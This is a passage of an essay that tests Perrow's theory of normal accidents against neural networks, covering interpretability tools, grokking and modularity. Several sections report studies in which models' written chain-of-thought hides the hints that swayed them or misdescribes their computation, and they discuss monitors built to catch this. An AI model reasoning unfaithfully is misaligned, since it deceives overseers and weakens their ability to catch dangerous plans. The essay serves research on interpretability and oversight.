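where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would lower the loss by about 11 per cent. A developer can therefore forecast how well a large model will predict text before spending the money to train it, provided that the training method stays much the same. This seems awkward for anyone who thinks that networks are full of unplanned interactions.

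Particular abilities are harder to forecast. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Terence Tao expected to be too hard for AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models. But this too was a failed prediction, and we cannot tell from it which parts of o3 interacted or whether any interaction was unusual.

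The predictable loss is no better as evidence against Perrow, because an average can be steady while rare cases are terrible. Suppose that a model's loss is 2 on ordinary text and 20 on one strange combination that turns up once in a million cases. The average is then

0.999999 × 2 + 0.000001 × 20 = 2.000018

No forecast of the average would be precise enough to reveal the difference. Average benchmark scores would not reveal it either, because a benchmark may contain only a few thousand questions and would probably not include the strange combination. Yet a service that handles a billion requests a day would receive that combination about a thousand times daily.

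Perrow's rough figure for system accidents in American nuclear plants is also an average, and it can't be used to predict which faults will combine. A plant's average output may also be easy to forecast for years before an accident. But a network with no dangerous combinations could have the same smooth loss curve, so the curve doesn't support Perrow's claim either.

Ordinary testing has a similar weakness. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes work by Uesato and colleagues, who trained a reinforcement learner in an environment where an adversary chose the disturbances. They found failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to produce. A system can therefore pass many tests with random disturbances and still fail catastrophically on a combination the tests missed.

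## Can the interactions inside a network be seen and understood in time?

Even when tests miss a dangerous combination, the interaction behind it is complex in Perrow's sense only if the people in charge cannot see it or cannot understand it in time. A crane operator whose hoist fails never planned for the load to fall, but he understands the problem at once. To understand an interaction in a network, an engineer may have seconds while a chatbot writes an answer, hours while an AI agent works through a task, or weeks while a company decides whether to release a model.

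### Visible numbers without meanings

The operators at Three Mile Island could not see into the reactor. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), reports that an official of the company that built the reactor was reluctant to add a direct gauge for the water level in the core because the gauge would create other problems. At one point the plant's computer was printing data an hour and a half late.

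Anyone who has a trained network's weights can record every activation while the model runs, run the same prompt again, and change a single number to see what happens. Nobody would experiment this way on a working reactor. But the activations are unlabeled, and there are a huge number of them. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries produces about 131,000 numbers per token in the residual stream alone, or 131 million for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Too much information can be as bad as too little, as at Three Mile Island, where so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some of them off.

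A developer can see a network's interactions but may still be unable to understand them. Perrow's definition requires only that interactions be either invisible or incomprehensible. For a company that rents a model over the internet, they are usually both.

A neural network matches Perrow's complex systems on two relevant rows of his table, *indirect information* and *limited understanding*. Engineers can read the activations directly, but they have to infer what the activations represent, usually by using a second network or from the model's behaviour. The match on limited understanding is closer, because training a large model is much like one of Perrow's transformation processes, which people know how to run without fully knowing why they work. The question is how far the tools for looking inside networks have changed either conclusion.

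### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers start by choosing a layer, running a large amount of text through the model, and recording the layer's activations, *x*. They then train a small second network on these recordings. It has two halves:

*a* = *f*(*Ex*) and *x̂* = *Da*

The encoder *E* turns the activations, *x*, into a much longer list, *a*, with one entry for each possible feature, and *f* sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The decoder *D* holds a direction for each feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training lowers the sum of the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* and a penalty that grows as more features become active. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use every feature a little, and *a* would be no easier to read than *x*. People or language models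 then label each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly.

The penalty can also hide which features are active. In the pentagon described earlier, features A and C together produce exactly the same activations as feature B at a strength of 0.62. An autoencoder with all five correct directions would show B alone, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Its reconstruction would exactly match what the later layers receive, but an engineer could not tell from the autoencoder's output that A and C were both active. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a correct explanation, although exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions than in two.

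### From features to attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work this out with attribution graphs, which they build separately for each prompt:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the model's feed-forward steps will add to the residual stream. In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones.
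2. They run the prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of the feed-forward steps. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes in as an "error node", so that the totals match the original model exactly. Attention stays fixed at the values it had on this prompt.
3. They calculate the connections. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.6, the effect is 1.2. The input to the later feature is the sum of all such effects.
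4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. They group and label the remaining features, then strengthen or suppress them in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, a small 18-layer language model completes the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt has supplied the N. The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method does not explain.

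The graphs hold attention fixed, which is a serious gap for anyone testing Perrow's claim. Attention depends on a query multiplied by a key, so two features can have a joint effect there that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and the graphs omit these interactions. When the researchers asked a model to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had picked 1945. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit features that matter because another feature has switched them off, such as the "can't answer" features in the circuit for admitting ignorance.

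### How much the graphs explain

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For the smaller, 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model entirely on transcoder features, without error nodes, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, but errors also build up from layer to layer.

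The graphs predict the effects of interventions moderately well. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

A graph small enough for people to read also explains less. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes a graph accounts for. For one acronym prompt, it was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

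Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, analyzing 1,000 prompts would take one person well over a year of full-time work and give satisfying insight into about 250 of them. At Three Mile Island, the newcomer's insight came about two hours into the accident, but more than half the core still melted.

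Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If that is typical, the method is least reliable on strange inputs, which are also the most likely to set off an interaction that nobody has met before.

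Engineers can work much faster with features they already understand. Once someone has found a feature like the toxic persona in GPT-4o, software can check its activity on every request. Like an alarm in a plant, this check reveals a known danger almost at once, but it helps little with an interaction nobody has identified.

### Automated interpretation

If the main obstacle is the shortage of people's time, language models could do the interpreting. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on single weights. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

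To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They also restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should repair very little. A rule passed if the first repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage and the second no more than 25 per cent. They chose each rule on one sample of text and tested it on new samples.

The table shows the share of non-zero weights that had a rule that passed. The first two models are sparse, meaning training forced most of their weights to zero, and the other two are ordinary dense networks.

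| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fall from left to right shows that explanations that seem good can fail a stricter test. For Pythia, about 29 of every 30 weights that seemed to have a good explanation no longer had one under that test. The sparse networks were also easier to explain when other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the interpreting, so the difference doesn't depend on one interpreter.

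The figure of 0.4 per cent may understate how much of a dense network people can understand. Single weights are a poor unit for such a network because many features share them, and researchers might do better with features or circuits. But the test was also lenient, because a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does or how its effect depends on other weights. All four networks were tiny by current standards.

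Computation is another limit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing still takes a lot of computation for long passages of step-by-step reasoning, which current models produce routinely. Better models for interpreting networks should reduce the human labour, perhaps quickly, but they can work only if something in the network has a short and accurate description.

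### Training networks with simpler circuits

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

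They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention step copies the type to the end.

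A circuit for closing brackets gives the best evidence that this kind of understanding is useful. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes both, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, so it wrongly closes only one.

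Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and long lists did cause it. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could cause the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness with long lists. The researchers understood an unwanted interaction between a list's depth and its length well enough to predict a failure before they saw it, so in Perrow's terms they had made the interaction linear, at least for themselves.

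Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they expect such models will probably never match the most capable ones. The three circuits they examined closely each took about a day of a researcher's time. They had picked these circuits because they looked simple, but the bracket circuit still had 283 connections to the rest of the network, plus 1,217 more through parts they left out of their account.

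Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a similar trade-off in nuclear power. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American designs but far less efficient, and the United States chose efficiency. AI developers have an even stronger incentive to choose efficiency if the simpler design costs 100 times as much to run.

Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained some sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. But they tried this on only two simple tasks, and they say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

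### Written reasoning as a gauge

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and people can follow it while the model works. If it were an accurate account of the computation, it would make a network's interactions much easier to understand in time.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes doesn't match what it computed. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying the 1, although it used two parallel paths. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but developed its own way of doing it. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way, because it showed whether the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed.

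Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning acknowledges its influence. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint, and across all the models the reasoning acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the influential hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

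These percentages depend partly on how answers are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A planted hint is also an artificial test, and text that omits one influence may still reveal a dangerous plan. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it does not match the computation exactly. Rates can also vary widely with the type of hint. In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

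The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who showed that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate step it described were active. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of.

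*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps but still give the correct answer, without mentioning a correction. Anyone who followed those steps would get the wrong answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

One of the chemical plants Perrow describes had an instrument with much the same fault. To start up part of the plant, operators lowered the pressure of the fuel gas and watched a temperature reading to judge the effect. According to *Normal Accidents*, the engineers later learned that the temperature was linked to the pressure over only part of the range. Outside that range, surplus fuel passed through unburned and the reading did not change, so an operator who relied on it could easily misjudge the pressure. A gauge like this can be more dangerous than one that never works, because people learn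 to trust it when it is accurate.

Unlike a thermometer reading, a model's written reasoning is part of the process it helps us observe, because each token becomes input for the next. When the model needs the intermediate steps, a reader sees some of the process directly rather than a report about it. The difficulty is telling when the model needs them.

Similarly, American missile-warning officers once knew what they had told their equipment to send to the command posts, but had no display of what it actually sent. When a faulty 46-cent chip changed the number of incoming missiles in a routine test message from zero to two, bomber crews started their engines. The officers later installed monitors for the outgoing signal. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) attempts a similar check on written reasoning by comparing the text with the model's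 internal states as both develop. The text and internal states followed more similar trends in faithful reasoning, particularly towards the end. But the internal states followed broadly the same path in both faithful and unfaithful reasoning, with smaller differences at particular stages, so this monitor also needs careful calibration.

An accurate monitor helps only if people believe it. At Three Mile Island, the operators noticed a spike in the reactor's pressure and attributed it to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. An engineer who knows that a model's reasoning is often incomplete and that feature labels are often wrong has equally good reason to dismiss a real warning.

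### Does experience with networks build up?

Perrow thought that complex systems could become less complex. *Normal Accidents* suggests that many production processes probably began as complex and tightly coupled, and that people designed out the unsuspected interactions as they gained experience. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine.

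Such learning can be slow and unreliable. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. An engineer who investigated wrote a warning, but it circulated inside the manufacturer and never reached the other plants. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer sent out new instructions, which proved dangerous at another plant several months later. Perrow reports that the next version was closer to the original instructions.

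The engineer at the chemical plant with the misleading temperature reading feared that the lessons of that incident would fade as the staff changed. With neural networks, the system itself also changes. Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after releasing the model. By then it had also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write thousands of words of reasoning, far more than the tracing method could handle. A transcoder learns to imitate one model's activations, so researchers generally have to train and label a new one for each new model.

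Knowledge about gauges may not carry over from one model to another either. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted the faithfulness of its reasoning better than its size did. Even within the DeepSeek family, Chen and colleagues measured faithfulness at 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while Young measured it at 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two studies scored answers differently, so the size of the change is uncertain. But an engineer who had learned how far to trust the first model's reasoning would still have to test the second's.

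Engineers can still use their methods and test questions on new models, and they now know to look for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning any model. The bracket mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted in a sparse model also occurred in dense ones, which suggests that different networks sometimes develop the same mechanism. Networks are also easier to learn from than power stations, because a popular model handles more requests in a day than a reactor crew will handle in a lifetime, and engineers who have saved the weights and the prompt can replay a failure as often as they like.

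Engineers may carry over mainly their simpler knowledge from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on separate data, and the classifiers shared far more of their simple effects than of their elaborate combinations. If language models behave similarly, each new model trained from scratch will keep many of the interactions engineers have come to expect and replace many of the rare ones they have only begun to find. A developer who fine-tunes the existing model instead can probably still use more of what people have learned about it.

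## Does it matter that nobody designed the parts?

However much engineers learn from running a network, they lack the plan of the inside that the builders of a power station start with. Perrow describes complex interactions as ones that "were not designed into the system by anybody". He adds, in the extracts that *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* reproduces, that no one intended the things involved to be linked. In a trained network, this is true of every learned interaction, including those that produce the right answers.

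At least three answers seem possible. We could say that networks are as complex as a system can be, because nobody planned any of the interactions they learn. We could say that Perrow's concept doesn't apply to them, because an interaction can be unplanned only if there was a plan for it to depart from. Or we could use the engineers' best available model of the network instead of a plan, and count an interaction as unplanned if that model gave them no reason to expect it.

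### What people choose in a network

Engineers do choose a network's architecture, data, objective and training procedure. For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113. Sums modulo 113 wrap round after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7.

| Choice | In the addition network |
|---|---|
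| Architecture | One transformer layer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and vectors of 128 numbers |
| Data | 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with their sums |
| Objective | A high probability for the correct sum |
| Training procedure | 40,000 passes through the data with a step size of 0.001, and "weight decay", which shrinks the weights slightly at every step |

None of these choices specifies a method of addition, but they strongly influenced what the network learned. Without weight decay or anything similar, the networks memorised the training pairs and did not learn to add the others.

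The data can matter as much. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on strings of letters that stand for reflections of a triangular tiling. The task was to predict which letters the shortest equivalent strings could begin or end with. With random strings, accuracy started to fall at length 5. When every string was in a standard form, accuracy held up to length 36, the longest they tried.

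### Perrow's wording on plans and intentions

The claim that networks are complex to the highest degree assumes that being unplanned is enough to make an interaction complex, but Perrow's definition requires the interaction to be unfamiliar, or "unplanned and unexpected". Tides, for example, are unplanned, but harbour masters expect them. If every undesigned interaction counted as complex, the term could not distinguish a network that adds small numbers from the largest language model. Perrow also says that complex interactions are few even in complex systems, which could not be true of a system where every learned interaction was complex.

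Planning an interaction does not by itself make it linear. Perrow writes that complex interactions may be "unintended ones, or intended but unfamiliar ones" (p. 77). His example of an intended but unfamiliar interaction is the seldom-used faucet in the reactor's containment building.

People design, build and run a neural network as a whole, and Perrow never required them to have designed each part. The view that the concept doesn't apply still has some support, because *Accidents, Normal* presents the theory as one about systems that "humans design, build and run", and a neuron has no specification to violate. But Perrow counts universities as complex, and nobody engineers the encounters between their members. *Accidents, Normal* observes that universities value unexpected interactions more than vocational schools do. Perrow's chart of systems also includes DNA, and he suggests genetic engineering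 as a recent addition to the list of risky systems, although a biologist who inserts a gene into a cell did not design the cell.

Perrow's own explanation of surprise favours using people's expectations in place of a designer's plans. He writes that the household mishaps at the start of his book were baffling because people had acted on their idea of "a world that we expected to exist". They had expectations about that morning even though nobody had designed it.

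His account of the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis gives a clearer example. Some hours into the fire, a trained crew boarded the ship and opened a door, and there was a series of explosions. They shut the door and gave up on that part of the ship because they thought the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions actually came from three small, nearly empty gas tanks just inside the door, which had burst in the heat. Someone had put the tanks there deliberately, and Perrow calls it a sensible place to store them. The interaction was complex because nothing the firefighters knew led them to expect it.

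This reading needs two safeguards. The engineers' model must rule out some outcomes in advance, because someone who says anything could happen is never surprised but hasn't predicted anything. It must also be the best model available to the people who build and run the network. Otherwise, a network would count as more complex just because a careless company hadn't read the research.

The two halves of Perrow's definition remain separate, though one could object that "expected" now means much the same as "comprehensible". The crane operator did not expect the hoist to fail but understood at once what would follow. Engineers now expect narrow fine-tuning to cause broad misalignment in some models, even though they cannot fully explain it.

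More strangely, this reading implies that a network can become less complex while its weights stay the same, because researchers have learned more about it. That fits Perrow's definition, which already depends on what is familiar to people, and he thought that experience made many industrial processes more linear. The reading also explains how a network can be complex without anyone having been negligent. People's best available model of the network may be reasonable but wrong, as in what John Downer calls an epistemic accident.

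### How the network adds

The addition network is a good test of whether people can come to expect structure that nobody designed. After training, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it turns numbers into angles. It does this at five "frequencies", *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, *w* is the angle 2π*k*/113, and their account has four steps:

1. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which mark a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
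2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. The output weights give every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

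The sums wrap round without any extra work, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

A single frequency would not separate the answers well. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. At the other four frequencies, 15 scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five frequencies count equally, 15 gets a total of 1.40, and 7 gets 5.

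The network first memorised the training pairs, in about 1,400 passes through the data. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Test results alone would have suggested that the ability appeared suddenly. Nanda and colleagues could follow its growth by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, but they could not predict when the jump would come.

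They checked their explanation in several ways. The weights and activations had regular, repeating patterns that were unlikely to arise by chance. The output weights consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single-frequency formula accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. When the researchers replaced the activity of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

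### Later corrections

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the feed-forward step and what comes out, but not how its neurons convert the input into the output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this conversion for a related family of networks. They found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral whose exact value is the score the network needs. They used this explanation and the network's weights to prove limits on the feed-forward step's error without running every pair of inputs.

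Those networks used a method that *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had reported. The paper called Nanda and colleagues' method the "clock", and found that a network with fixed, uniform attention seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The paper called this the "pizza" method, because the average lies inside the circle and the network has to determine which slice it is in. Two points on opposite sides of the circle always average to the centre, where the slices meet, so the method fails on such pairs. Networks compensate by using several circles. A pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent of the time with three.

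If a small change to the attention step produces a different algorithm, engineers have little chance of predicting what the next network will do. But two later papers dispute that the algorithms differ. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the correct one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the paper's experiments agree with this.

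In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then re-examined the trained networks that Zhong's team had published. They found the same flat disc in the first-layer activity of both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, and concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Nanda and colleagues had also described most neurons as already multiplying waves in *a* by waves in *b*, but on the newer account the first-layer neurons receive only a wave in *a* added to a wave in *b*. These corrections overturned the account of the second step but not the circles or the handful of frequencies.

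Other results suggest that this knowledge carries over to new tasks. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found every frequency in use, with no clear pattern. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, ordered the numbers by exponent. In that order, 496 of the 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to a single frequency, compared with none in ordinary order. Multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents, and the network had used this to turn multiplication into addition, then applied much the same trigonometry. Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten primes and with about 80 per cent of the random sets of starting weights, though the frequencies varied.

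So a researcher who trains such a network today can expect it to use the general method, but can't predict the frequencies, and about one network in five may not follow the pattern. People can also learn something new from structure that nobody designed. Grigsby and colleagues saw that, for one task, their network's attention concentrated on the start of the string. This led them to prove that the first six letters of a string in standard form always determine the answer, a result they had not found in the literature.

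The explanation of the addition network is good evidence that people can understand structure nobody designed, but it is weaker evidence about large models. The network has fewer than a quarter of a million weights and a single task with a known mathematical theory, yet specialists were still correcting the explanation almost three years later. Grigsby and colleagues mention a similar dispute over networks that combine permutations, where one group of experts rejected another's account of what the networks had learned.

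### Order without a designer

Large networks would be easier to predict if training tended to divide them into modules. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a general reason to expect modules in systems that nobody designed. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts. The first builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into each larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. The second's watch falls to pieces if he is interrupted before finishing it. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and that this explains why nature is full of systems made of subsystems.

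The argument does not transfer easily to training, because gradient descent changes all the weights a little at each step and a network does not fall apart if someone pauses the program. Simon's example of a faulty safe is closer. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings takes about 50 billion billion tries to open by chance, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The gradients used in training are a little like the clicks, because they indicate partial progress. But the best value for one weight depends on the others, whereas the dials can be set one by one. Simon's reasoning therefore allows for modules in a network but does not show that they are likely.

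Simon's description of what modules would look like is more useful. In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly across its boundary. Simon gives the example of a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, the cubicles in a room are all at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and because it responds only to the average temperature of the others in the long run, one thermometer per room is enough.

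The addition network largely fits this description. Its 433 well-understood neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the output only at its own frequency. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for example, barely interact with the other groups until the network adds up the scores. In a large language model, all the layers share the residual stream, which makes it harder to keep groups separate in this way. Simon met a similar difficulty in economies, where most industries trade with only a few others but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. He thought this qualified his theory but did not refute it.

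Weak connections can also have larger effects than their strength suggests. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls non-linearity a problem for near-decomposability, because Simon's theory assumes that a weak connection has a small effect. In the pentagon of five features, two leaks that are harmless separately can together produce a false feature. An engineer who ignored every connection that weak would usually be right, but would never foresee the exceptions.

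Perrow's "interactive complexity" is easy to confuse with the philosopher William Wimsatt's "interactional complexity" (Wimsatt 1974), which concerns the different ways scientists divide up the same system. An anatomist and a physiologist may draw the boundaries between an animal's parts in different places, and the animal is interactionally complex if important causes cross from one set of parts to another. Unlike Perrow's concept, Wimsatt's does not depend on what people expect and can follow.

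A transformer is probably complex in Wimsatt's sense, because its layers, neurons, features and circuits have different boundaries and all affect one another. It could still be linear in Perrow's sense if engineers knew those effects well. Nguyen found that the same neurons looked disorderly in one description and almost perfectly orderly in another, so a failure to find structure may only mean that researchers have used the wrong description.

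### Designed modules that stop being separate

Unlike trained neural networks, climate models have parts that people designed, with separate modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and so on. Even so, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that these models can be tested only as wholes, and that understanding them analytically is extremely difficult or even impossible. According to the conference abstract *Fixing High-ECS Models*, they trace this to "fuzzy modularity", which arises because the modules interact in such complex ways that scientists struggle to attribute an error to any one of them. The abstract is about whether scientists can still make piecemeal repairs to recent models that gave unsuitable values for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide.

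In *Holism, or the erosion of modularity*, Lenhard (2018) blames this erosion on three techniques that modellers can't entirely avoid. In parameterisation, they replace a process too small for the model to represent, such as the formation of a cloud, with a simple formula. In tuning, they adjust the numbers in such formulas until the whole model's output looks right. In kludging, they add a fix that works but has no good theoretical justification.

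Suppose a climate model's cloud module makes it 0.3 degrees too warm, and tuning has made the ice module 0.3 degrees too cold, so the total is correct. Installing a perfect cloud module would then make the whole model worse. Each module has a designer, but neither designer planned for the errors to cancel out.

If this is right, these systems are hard to understand mainly because people adjust the parts to suit the output of the whole, and having a designer for each part does not remove that difficulty. Training a network is almost entirely this kind of adjustment, which would help explain why one layer of a language model so often counteracts the layer before it. The comparison also suggests that the absence of a designer is not the decisive difference between networks and older technology.

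However, Lenhard and Winsberg may be too pessimistic. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that climate scientists do trace errors successfully, which suggests that they have a working knowledge of how their models behave, even if they cannot put all of it into words. O'Loughlin recommends that they state in advance which errors they think likely and keep a list of known ones. Developers of neural networks could do the same, which would give them a written record of what they expected.

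### Robust to the expected, fragile otherwise

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle propose a theory of systems that design or evolution has optimised for high output in the presence of some hazard. The theory makes no distinction between the two processes. They argue that such systems become efficient and robust to the uncertainties they were optimised for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. These systems also have specialised structures that would hardly ever arise at random, and the sizes of events in them follow a power law.

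According to *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025), an essay on technology and AI, Carlson and Doyle's main example in a 1999 paper was the internet. The internet copes well with large changes in traffic and with the loss of routers and lines, but it is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. They called this combination "robust-yet-fragile". The essay claims that fine-tuning with human feedback forces language models into the same state, but it offers no measurements.

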